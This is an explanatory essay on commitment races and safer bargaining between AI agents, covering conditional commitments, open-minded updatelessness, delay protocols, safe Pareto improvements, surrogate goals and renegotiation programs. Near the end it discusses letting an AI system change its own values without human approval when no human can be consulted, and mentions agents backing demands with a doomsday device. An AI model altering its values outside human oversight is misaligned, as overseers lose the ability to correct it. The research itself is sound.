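An agent can specify in its commitment how it will use what it learns, instead of controlling what it learns. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post proposed that the agent commit early to a bargaining method but leave the facts open until it meets a bargaining partner. The two would then agree on a model of the world by some procedure and apply a bargaining solution such as Nash or Kalai-Smorodinsky to that model.

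This would prevent clashes caused by factual mistakes. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept the Nash solution, but Alice believes she could get 4 points elsewhere if the deal fails, while Bob believes she would get nothing. The Nash solution gives her 7 points and Bob 3 if she is right, and 5 each if he is right. If they commit to numbers straight away, she demands 7, he demands 5, and the deal fails. If they commit to the method instead, they first settle what Alice could get elsewhere, then use the division that follows from it.

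The commenter accepted that agents would still have to choose which bargaining solutions to allow, which is a smaller version of the original problem. Agents would also have to choose which procedures for settling the facts to allow, and another agent might use a reasonable one they had never thought of. Kokotajlo asked what would happen with agents that were otherwise cooperative but didn't want to agree on a model at all. Kokotajlo had seen several attractive commitments turn out to be dangerous and wanted a stronger reason to think this one was safe.

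One idea is to add a trusted "deliberation module" to the agent, which would stick to its method unless the other side gave reasons that convinced the module. Kokotajlo liked this idea, provided that the module was neither a coward nor a bully. The module would have to reason about universal principles and natural meeting points rather than about which answer would work best given the agent's current beliefs.

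Alice and Bob can't exchange reasons or compare evidence, so to agree on a model, each would have to work out what the procedure would produce from both agents' information. They might be able to do this if they can read each other's beliefs in their code. But if Bob knows that Alice will take his beliefs into account, he has an incentive to avoid learning about her 4 points.

### Choosing the exceptions

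Another commenter thought people underrate conditional commitments in general. On this view, early commitment is a problem only because the agent may have a wrong picture of the world, so it should make its commitment conditional on that picture. It can even allow for other agents' commitments that it hasn't thought of, as long as those agents can predict how it will react. This would also give others a reason to correct the agent's mistakes.

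Kokotajlo replied that the agent still has to decide which conditions to include. Suppose Alice plans to refuse any demand above 5, with some exceptions. She might sensibly make an exception for agents that honestly use a different bargaining solution. As she looks for other exceptions, she eventually realises that some agents will demand 9 whatever she commits to. If she is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, she makes an exception for them too. Agents that foresee this can profit by becoming that kind of agent. To prevent this, she would have to finish her list before she thought of such agents, so she again has a reason to hurry.

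The commenter thought only humans and badly built AI systems would have this problem, since no agent that reliably takes one box in Newcomb's problem should make such an exception. Kokotajlo pointed out that an evidential agent reliably takes one box and would still make the exception. The commenter then said that updateless and functional decision theory need a solution to this problem anyway, and that allowing exceptions doesn't make it harder. That seems right, but it also means exceptions don't solve the problem for those theories.

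Another commenter suggested a general clause for honest oversights. An agent would use its best current definition of bullying and refuse to give in to it, but would reconsider if it met a principle it really hadn't thought of. In the war over bargaining solutions, such a clause could let both systems stand down. If one had already retaliated, it could apologise, pay compensation and prove that it had made an honest mistake.

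The commenter saw that this might fail in acausal trade. If Bob simulates only the first 100 steps of Alice's thinking and she realises her mistake on step 101, he will never know. A clause for oversights therefore works only if the other side simulates the agent long enough to see it used. Agents who never meet also can't apologise to each other afterwards.

Researchers are still interested in conditional commitments because they can be very beneficial in other settings. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict between AI systems, notes that they could allow cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it warns that the same ability to make credible commitments could let several parties lock in incompatible demands.

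### Plans that allow for new ideas

Alice can't list an exception for something that has never occurred to her. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, examine what an updateless agent should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. They call this awareness growth. It happens when a player discovers partway through a game that there is a rule they had never heard of, whereas a player who wonders if an opponent holds the ace is facing ordinary uncertainty.

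A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and carries on with its plan. This may be impossible, for instance if the new rule forbids the plan's next move. An open-minded agent works out what probabilities it should have started with if it had been aware of the new possibility from the beginning. It then switches to the policy that looks best under those probabilities, among the policies consistent with what it has already done.

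Their example is a version of Chicken. A predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and moves first, and Alice sees its move before choosing her own. She gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and it drives on, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor gives its best response to her policy, so it swerves if she would drive on regardless and drives on if she would swerve. A "crazy" predictor drives on whatever her policy is.

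Let p be the probability of a crazy predictor. If Alice never swerves, she crashes only into crazy predictors, and her average payoff is −10p. If she swerves whenever the predictor drives on, both kinds of predictor drive on and she always gets −1. Swerving is therefore better if p is above 10%.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans never to swerve, and expects every predictor to give way. Then she sees one driving straight at her, and it occurs to her that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she drives on. If she is open-minded, her choice depends on how likely she should have considered crazy predictors at the start:

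| Probability she should have given to crazy predictors | Average if she never swerves | Average if she swerves when the predictor drives on | Open-minded choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | −0.2 | −1 | Drive on |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

She uses the approaching car only as a reminder of a possibility she had missed, not as evidence in the usual way. If she treated it as ordinary evidence, she would be choosing between swerving for −1 and a certain crash. She would always swerve, so every normal predictor would drive on.

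The same reasoning works in the ten-point game. Suppose Alice plans always to ask for 5, then realises that a share s of agents will demand 6 on principle, whatever she does. If she sticks to 5, she averages 5(1 − s). If she gives way to demands for 6, agents who foresee this will all demand 6, and she gets 4 from everyone. She should therefore give way only if s is above 20%. For agents who insist on 9, giving way would leave her with 1 point from everyone, so s would have to be above 80%. An open-minded Alice can concede to a fairly common idea of fairness without giving in to every extreme demand.

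This depends heavily on s. Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting such probabilities as an input to their model and don't specify one. Under one popular rule, the agent keeps the ratios between its old probabilities unchanged, but that doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If Alice divides her belief equally between normal and crazy predictors, she swerves. If she thinks about how evolution would shape the agents she might meet, she may decide that crazy ones are too rare to matter.

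Whether awareness growth needs special treatment is also disputed. An agent could start with a catch-all hypothesis, such as "something I haven't thought of". De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that orthodox Bayesian theory is well suited to such cases, against the common view that it would have to rely on defective catch-alls. In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, its authors agreed that a catch-all could make Alice more careful about committing. But once she thinks specifically of crazy predictors, she still has to decide whether to use her old probabilities or the ones she now thinks she should have had.

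### Exploiting an open mind

Predictors can exploit open-mindedness. Suppose an open-minded Alice would give crazy predictors a 50% chance once she thought of them. A normal predictor can foresee this, so it drives on to make her think of them, and she swerves. She gets −1 from a predictor that would have swerved if she had stayed closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best from its revised starting point. They consider an agent that is open-minded except where this would let others exploit it. In their game, that agent never swerves, so it crashes into every crazy predictor, even if it now believes that half the predictors are crazy. They think this policy gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation, and would rather the agent were exploited sometimes.

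One commenter objected that in ordinary Chicken any way of revoking a commitment gives up value, because the commitment works by being irrevocable. An opponent who knows that Alice might change her mind has less reason to swerve. The commenter also argued that a "crazy" opponent could be a normal one that committed first. The authors replied that Alice gives up value only against normal predictors, and that she gains on average across all the opponents she now thinks she should have expected.

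Kokotajlo thought the commitment race would just become a race to influence what other agents became aware of. An agent could commit to some crazy strategy, expecting Alice to become aware of it, revise her starting beliefs and give way. The authors answered that this leaves Alice no worse off than if she had known about crazy agents from the start, since she would have chosen to swerve then too. She also gains the freedom to keep thinking. Others have an incentive to make her aware only of things she would have wanted to know about anyway.

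Kokotajlo accepted that an agent's revised starting beliefs are probably harder to change than its ordinary ones. Only a new kind of behaviour can change them, so if Alice already knows that some agents demand 9, another such demand has no effect on her starting beliefs. Kokotajlo thought this plausibly eases the problem but wanted to see how much of it remains.

According to DiGiovanni, open-mindedness helps if Alice and Bob clash only because neither had heard of the other's bargaining solution. It doesn't help if each deliberately keeps their demand from depending on the other's, because then neither has overlooked anything.

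Alice can be open-minded without receiving any message, since she can become aware of a new possibility by thinking or by simulating Bob. But her open-mindedness can affect what Bob does only if he foresees ideas she hasn't had yet. Macé and colleagues note that a closed-minded policy may be easier to simulate and therefore a more effective commitment, which could give an open-minded agent a reason to close its mind.

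### Eventually facing facts

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski (2024) argues that updateless agents need some way to revise their starting beliefs even when nobody is trying to exploit them. In one example, the predictor from counterfactual mugging comes back every week, always using the result of the same coin toss. The toss went against the agent, but an updateless agent pays $100 every week forever for the sake of a world in which it would have received $10,000 each week. Demski suspects that many people would begin to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

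In another example, an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to live on Earth or in a world run by lizards, who greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the normal way. The agent then behaves on Earth as the lizards would want, however much evidence it sees that it isn't in their world. An agent needs broad starting beliefs to learn, and these include many strange worlds. By the same logic, Alice might turn down a good deal with Bob to please agents that exist only in her early beliefs.

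Demski considers a requirement called eventual learning. At any time, the agent is updateless relative to the beliefs it held at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. So the agent can be updateless about recent facts, but it eventually accepts every fact. Demski uses this requirement to make the problem clear and does not present it as a firm rule of rationality.

Another idea is to let the agent's hypotheses bargain with each other. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times, again using a single toss. Under Nash bargaining with nothing for either side if they disagree, the agent maximises the product of its final wealth in the two possible worlds:

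| Times the agent pays | Wealth if the toss had gone its way | Wealth if it went against it | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. An ordinary updateless agent that valued every dollar equally would pay all five times. Demski calls the bargaining idea hand-wavy, and an obvious gap is that the agent in the world where it pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to bargain.

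Dai wasn't persuaded that updateless agents have a special problem. An ordinary agent might also start with a strong belief that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and Dai argued that good starting beliefs would solve both problems. Demski replied that evidence can weaken an ordinary agent's belief, whereas an updateless agent acts on the original probability whatever it sees. But when another commenter suggested that lizards who reward a behaviour might be balanced by others who punish it, Demski admitted to overstating how often such worlds would matter.

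A further objection was that updateless agents can learn, because their policies can depend on what they observe. Suppose an AI gives equal odds to its designers valuing puppies or rainbows. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows. The AI does best by finding out which they value and acting on it, which averages 95, while always making rainbows averages 50. Demski answered with hypotheses called nosy neighbours, under which the designers' values also apply to what happens in the world where the other hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if the designers value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, an average of 100. Learning still averages 95, so the AI ignores the evidence.

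Soto's objection, the most important one for bargaining, was that an agent has no general test for which updates are safe. If Alice revises her starting beliefs when she decides that different ones would be better, another agent can reward or punish her for doing so. Demski thought an agent could get some of the benefits of both approaches, for instance by paying the predictor on some occasions and refusing on others. Soto agreed that an agent could divide its decisions this way but said that the conflict remains in each decision.

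Eventual learning also seems risky against a patient opponent. If Alice eventually accepts every fact, she will eventually accept that Bob has committed to 9. If the bargain is still open then and Bob can predict what she will do next, she has only delayed giving in. To benefit from her updatelessness, she needs to settle the deal while she can still disregard his commitment.

### Commitments with a cooling-off period

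The Boomerang protocol is meant to prevent clashes by making every commitment provisional at first. It is named after a steering wheel that flies back to the driver who threw it out, giving them one last chance to catch it. Agents make their commitments through a shared record-keeper, such as a blockchain or a powerful international body, that everyone trusts to record when each was made.

1. An agent publishes a commitment. It becomes binding only after a fixed delay, which the agent can't shorten.
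2. Before the delay ends, the agent decides whether to confirm or withdraw, and sends the record-keeper this decision in scrambled form. Nobody can read it yet, but the agent can no longer change it.
3. After the delay, the agent reveals the decision. The record-keeper rejects the commitment if the decision doesn't match the scrambled version.
4. A decision may depend on another agent's decision only if the other agent's delay ends first.

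The secrecy prevents a second race. If Alice could show Bob early that she had confirmed, she would be committed before the delay ended. The protocol therefore lets anyone who learns a decision too soon cancel the commitment, which makes it dangerous for Alice to tell Bob.

Suppose each driver's payoff in Chicken is -100 for a crash, -20 for swerving, and 10 for driving on while the other swerves. The delay is one minute. After one second, Alice publishes a commitment to drive on. Bob publishes the same commitment a second later, before he has seen hers. In an ordinary race, they would now be certain to crash. Here, Bob's delay ends after Alice's, so he can withdraw his commitment if she confirms hers. She confirms, so he withdraws and swerves.

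This decision is safer for Bob than confirming regardless. If Alice withdraws, he gets 10 either way, but if she confirms, he loses 20 instead of 100. It also gives both drivers an obvious outcome to expect: whoever committed first drives on.

An extra rule lets agents improve on a hasty result. An agent can let its earlier commitment depend on its own later one, if the other side accepts. Bob could then offer a deal in which both cars stop, he publicly admits that Alice is braver, and he pays her 1. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

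The protocol doesn't remove the advantage of being first. If Alice and Bob both commit to 9 in the ten-point game and Alice is a second earlier, she gets 9 and he gets 1. Agents therefore still race at the very beginning, though the race no longer has to end in a crash. Bob might also confirm his commitment anyway to build a ruthless reputation, or hire a trusted go-between to submit a decision he has already announced. Agents could also avoid the delay by committing somewhere else, so the protocol works only if nearly everyone uses the same record-keeper and finds other commitments less convenient or less credible. Its designer considered this the hardest part.

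Alice and Bob have no record-keeper and no common clock, so nothing establishes whose delay ends first. They could both imagine a record-keeper, but they would have to imagine the same one and agree on the logical order of their commitments. Scrambling their decisions wouldn't keep them secret either. If Bob can simulate Alice, he can find out before she submits anything whether she will confirm. Her provisional commitment would then influence him as much as a binding one.

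## Reducing the cost of a clash

The remedies so far try to stop Alice and Bob from making incompatible demands. Alice and Bob could also accept that their demands will sometimes conflict, and arrange in advance to lose less when that happens. In the ten-point game, two agents who each ask for slightly more than half get nothing, so such an arrangement could save them a lot.

### Punishment in proportion

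*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a scheme for two agents who each commit to a share of a pie before seeing the other's claim. Suppose each claims 51%. Each agent's commitment then includes two penalties:

1. It destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%.
2. It destroys a further 0.5% of the pie for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%.

If both start with 50%, the first penalty cuts them to 49%. Each is now 2% short of its claim, so the second penalty takes another 1% from each and leaves them with 48%. That makes them 3% short, which raises the second penalty to 1.5% and leaves them with 47.5%. The steps keep halving. If x is the share at which they stop, then

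x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. An overlap of 2% has cost the pair 6% of the pie, but they keep the other 94%.

The second penalty is there because the first doesn't deter anyone. Alice could claim 70% in the hope that Bob claims only 30%. If he claims 50% instead, the first penalty cuts her back to 50%, which is what she would have got by claiming 50% herself. The same equations show what happens with and without the second penalty when Bob claims 50%:

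| Alice claims | First penalty only (Alice, Bob) | Both penalties (Alice, Bob) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 51% | 50, 49 | 49, 48 |
| 60% | 50, 40 | 40, 30 |
| 70% | 50, 30 | 30, 10 |

The rate of 0.5% also matters, because if each agent destroyed 1% for every 1% it fell short, each round of destruction would lead to another just as large, and an overlap of 2% would destroy the whole pie.

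Even at the lower rate, the scheme helps only with small overlaps. If both agents claim d%, each gets (200 − 3d)%, which is 35% when they claim 55%, 20% when they claim 60%, and nothing when they claim 67% or more. The post's author expects superintelligent agents to make closely matching claims because they will understand each other's biases. If the claims total less than 100%, backup commitments divide most of the remainder. The scheme would therefore help two agents whose bargaining solutions differ by a fraction of a unit, but not two who both demand 9 points out of 10.

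### Improvements that hold however the bargaining goes

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. In their 2022 work on delegated game playing, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer asked how people who send delegates to bargain for them could make such an improvement when they can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every agent at least as well off as they would have been under the original bargaining, however it would have gone.

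*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two parties who might go to war over a territory. The parties tell their delegates to replace any war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have. Suppose the territory is worth 10, the first party would win the war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 3. War is then worth 3 to the first party and 1 to the second, while the lottery is worth 6 and 4. If the delegates would have reached a deal anyway, the lottery never takes place.

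Neither party has to soften its demands or agree with the other about what is fair. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni regards these as the main strengths of the approach. An agent that lowers its demands to avoid conflict invites exploitation, and one that raises them makes conflict more likely. The lottery avoids both problems as long as the parties bargain as they would have without it.

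Surrogate goals are an older example. An agent adds a new goal to its values so that anyone who wants to threaten it will threaten that goal instead of what it originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named and published it in 2017.

Suppose Alice can threaten to harm something Bob values, but would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. Bob gives himself a strong dislike of something otherwise harmless, such as the melting of a particular coin. Alice would lose 9.9 by melting the coin, and Bob makes sure he is exactly as likely to give in to a threat to melt it as to the original threat. Alice then prefers to threaten the coin. She has almost no reason to change her demand, because Bob's chance of giving in is the same. If he refuses and she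 carries out the threat, she loses slightly less and he loses nothing he originally valued. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to build such goals into language-model agents.

An agent needs a further reason to choose a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld has pointed out that a change can be better for everyone than the default without being an agent's best option. Both parties do better with the lottery than with war, but the first party might do even better by sending a tougher delegate.

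### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for improvements that each agent would choose for itself. In their model, two players simultaneously submit programs that can read each other's code, as in work on program equilibrium. But neither player knows which program the other will submit. Each submits the program that is best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

Programs that can respond to each other can still clash if the people who submit them have wrong beliefs about each other's programs. In one example, the programs are two people's AI assistants, which are trying to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to both. Both people get 0 if the assistants don't agree on a slot. Each person expects the other's program to insist on its own user's favourite slot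 unless it meets a program that never gives way. So each submits a program that never gives way, and they don't meet.

A renegotiation program adds a fallback to whatever program a player would otherwise have used, which the paper calls the default. It works like this:

1. Check whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, play the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
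3. If that outcome wastes something, look up the replacement that each program proposes for it. A replacement must be at least as good for both players.
4. If the two replacements match, carry them out. Otherwise, play the defaults.

In the scheduling example, both programs could switch to the third slot whenever they fail to agree, so that each person gets 1. The replacement outcome can also be quite unpleasant. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80% and has a doomsday device to back up its demand. Their programs replace the use of the device with an ordinary struggle for control, which is still a conflict but less destructive.

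Adding the fallback seems to leave a player no worse off. If Alice adds it and Bob doesn't, or if their replacements differ, she gets what her default would have got her. If the replacements match, she gets at least that much. This holds as long as Bob's program doesn't treat her worse merely because she has a fallback. DiGiovanni and colleagues think that condition is plausible because, when her program doesn't renegotiate with his, it treats him exactly as its default would.

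### A floor under the worst outcome

The replacements have to match, so the players could clash again over which one to use. In the ten-point game, Alice would like to replace a clash with 9 points for her and 1 for Bob, and he would like the reverse. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by having each program propose a set of acceptable outcomes instead of a single one. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule selects an outcome from the overlap that wastes as little as possible.

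Suppose that 9 is the largest demand anyone can make, and that Alice and Bob have both demanded it.

- Alice's program accepts any outcome that gives Bob exactly 1 point and gives her between 1 and 9.
- Bob's program accepts any outcome that gives Alice exactly 1 point and gives him between 1 and 9.
- The only outcome in both sets is 1 point each, which they can bring about by each asking for 1.

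Two demands for 9 therefore give each player 1 point instead of 0. An agent that fully concedes to a demand for 9 also gets 1 point. In general, if both players extend their programs in this way, neither ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other. More precisely, each gets at least the lowest payoff it could receive among the outcomes where neither player can do better without the other doing worse.

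Alice doesn't offer more than this because Bob could exploit it. If her set included an outcome that gave him 3, he could remove from his own set everything that gave him less. He would then get 3 from a clash but only 1 from giving way. As long as her fallback gives him no more than he would get by giving way completely, he can't gain by provoking a clash to get the fallback.

Her set also has to depend on Bob's program. Against some programs, she might get 5 points by renegotiating, and adding an outcome worth 1 point to her could lead the shared rule to pick that outcome instead. Her program therefore calculates what she would otherwise get and adds only outcomes at least as good for her.

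In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that Yudkowsky described a procedure in 2013 that gives the same guarantee when everyone uses it. Their 2024 result adds conditions under which each agent would choose to take part.

The value of the guarantee depends on the game. If agents can demand all 10 points, an agent that concedes fully gets nothing, so the floor is 0. In Alice and Bob's original trade of resources, the hardest bargain Bob would accept leaves him with the 3.16 he would have had without a deal, so a floor at that level doesn't help him either. The floor is useful when a clash is worse than giving in, as when agents fight wars or carry out threats.

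The floor can also favour one side. In the example where the best deals ran from 0 for Alice and 10 for Bob to 10 for Alice and 7 for Bob, Bob gets at least 7 in every one. If they can throw away part of the gains, the floor guarantees Bob 7 and Alice 0. Bob can then insist on his 7.69 without risking anything, while Alice still risks all of her 10.

### Whether the floor invites hard demands

Bob's safety in that example suggests that a floor could encourage hard demands more generally. The harm from a clash deters agents from making such demands, and a floor reduces that harm.

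In the commit-or-wait game, a floor of 1 changes only the outcome in which both commit, which used to leave them with nothing (Alice's payoffs first):

| | Bob waits | Bob commits to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice waits** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Alice commits to 9** | 9, 1 | 1, 1 |

If Bob waits, Alice gets 9 by committing and 5 by waiting. If he commits, she gets 1 either way. Committing is therefore at least as good as waiting whatever he does, and better if there is any chance he waits. Without the floor, she would do better to wait whenever she thought he was more than 80% likely to commit.

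If both agents adjust their behaviour to the floor, they end up worse off. In the equilibrium where both use the same strategy, the effect of different floors is:

| Floor | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 79% | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Each clash does less harm, but clashes become so much more common that the agents' average score falls from 1.8 points to 1. If the agents kept committing 80% of the time, as they did without a floor, a floor of 1 would raise their average to 2.44. So the value of the floor depends on whether agents demand more because they know it is there.

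The theorem by DiGiovanni and colleagues doesn't rule this out. It shows that adding a fallback to an otherwise unchanged program doesn't hurt the player, assuming the other side's program won't respond to the fallback by offering worse terms. But a player who expects a fallback can also choose a harder default. If both players do so here, each still gets the guaranteed 1 point, so the theorem holds even though both would have done better on average without the floor.

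An agent that randomly refuses hard demands can remove the incentive to make them by refusing slightly more often, at least if its opponents take its policy into account. With no floor, Yudkowsky's rule required Bob to accept a demand for 9 less than 5/9 of the time. If Alice gets 1 point when he refuses, he has to accept less than half the time, because an even chance of 9 or 1 is worth 5 to her. Bob then gets 1 point whether he accepts or refuses, instead of an average of about 0.56.

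### Keeping the demands unchanged

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, calls the temptation to demand more a moral hazard, by analogy with people who take less care once they are insured. If Bob expects that joining an arrangement will lead Alice to demand more, he has a reason to stay out. So he might join only if she meets some condition on how she chooses her demands, and the agenda considers two such conditions.

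Under participation independence, Alice demands what she would have demanded if Bob hadn't joined. This protects Bob's bargaining position, because joining can't make her demand more. The condition holds automatically when both sides submit programs simultaneously, since neither can see the other's decision before making its own.

But participation independence doesn't pass the commit-or-wait test. Suppose Alice is confident that Bob will join, so she commits to 9 every time. She would make the same demand if he had not joined, because she chose it before finding out. She therefore satisfies participation independence even though the floor has made her more aggressive.

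Foreknowledge independence is a stricter condition that requires Alice to demand what she would have demanded if she had known beforehand that Bob wouldn't join. She would then have expected a clash to leave her with nothing, and would have committed only 80% of the time. If both agents meet this condition, they keep the average of 2.44. The condition also limits the harm if the arrangement fails, because Alice makes no extra demands on agents who stay out. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider the condition important but that the exact argument for requiring it is unclear.

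Surrogate goals may let an agent that knows about a floor bargain as if there weren't one. If Bob first gives himself a real dislike of the coin being melted, and only then decides what to demand, a clash that ends with a melted coin still seems just as bad to him. He is therefore as cautious as before, although his original values are safer. If he settles his demands before adding the surrogate goal, he can choose them knowing that a clash won't harm anything he now cares about. DiGiovanni writes that surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

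### When agents would join

The agenda lists three reasons why an agent might refuse an arrangement that would leave everyone better off. Others who join might bargain harder against the agent. Those who stay out might also bargain harder, because they have noticed that the agent is willing to join. And agents might insist on different arrangements, for example if one party to the war wants a lottery that reflects its chance of winning and the other wants a coin toss.

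The 2024 paper gives conditions under which none of these problems arises, but DiGiovanni is now less satisfied with some of them. In their summary of the result, Macé and colleagues called the required beliefs about other agents mild. The reasoning was that Bob gains nothing by punishing Alice for a fallback that never gives him more than a full concession. The agenda raises two objections:

- Bob may not base his demand on the details of Alice's program, perhaps because he worries that responding to details would let her exploit him. If he goes by something cruder, such as whether she uses fallbacks at all, he may demand more from everyone who does.
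- The paper's algorithm offers the floor to any program of the right general form, however aggressively that program renegotiates. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that the other side then has little to lose by being more aggressive. Alice could withhold the floor from programs that do this, but nobody has confirmed that the proof still works with this change.

Alice also needs to verify what Bob's program would have done if hers had been different, so that she can tell whether he demanded 9 because she offered a floor. Reading his final program may be enough to check this, but foreknowledge independence also depends on which program he would have chosen if he had held different beliefs. An agent might learn that by simulating his deliberation, but not from a rough impression of him.

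In acausal bargaining, Alice and Bob don't need a server to exchange programs if each can predict the other's, but they have to arrive at compatible forms of renegotiation without discussing them. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agents have no conflict over the shared rule for selecting an outcome, because each can adjust its set of acceptable outcomes to suit any rule. But in their argument one player names a rule and the others accept it, which Alice and Bob can't do. The rule makes no difference, though, when the sets overlap at a single outcome, as they did after the two demands for 9.

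### One agent moving first

The paper's proof also assumes that agents choose their programs independently. Macé and colleagues explain that each agent must believe its choice gives almost no evidence about the other's, or must ignore such evidence, as a causal agent does. This assumption fits poorly with agents like Alice and Bob, who predict each other and may choose partly to influence what the other predicts. DiGiovanni says unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need the assumption, but that this still needs checking.

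In the ten-point game, if Alice commits to 9 first and Bob foresees it, he normally gives way to get 1 point. If a fallback guarantees each of them 1 point in a clash, Bob gets that point either way and may as well refuse, which would reduce Alice's payoff from 9 to 1. Alice therefore has a reason to commit without a fallback. She could instead offer a slightly lower one, such as 0.9 points each. Bob would then still prefer to give way, and both would lose much less in a clash than with no fallback. But this works only if Bob's program recognises the fallback and includes a matching one.

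If Alice has already committed to a program with no fallback, Bob can't add one for her. DiGiovanni warns that if agents are harder to persuade when one of them moves first, an agent might miss an improvement by committing too late. Committing too early is also risky, because an agent that hastily commits to a crude demand may be unable to renegotiate. An agent that fixes its demands before adopting a surrogate goal may also give others a reason not to cooperate with it.

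A rule made for a different purpose could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. In the agenda's example, developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval, to keep it from becoming misaligned. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have made an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult a human.

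DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. The agenda therefore focuses on keeping the option open, partly by testing whether current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that the group has published initial results from such tests and is building a benchmark of how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements. It has very few people to work on these improvements, however. DiGiovanni's impression is that current models are mostly poor at such reasoning, even when given substantial background material.
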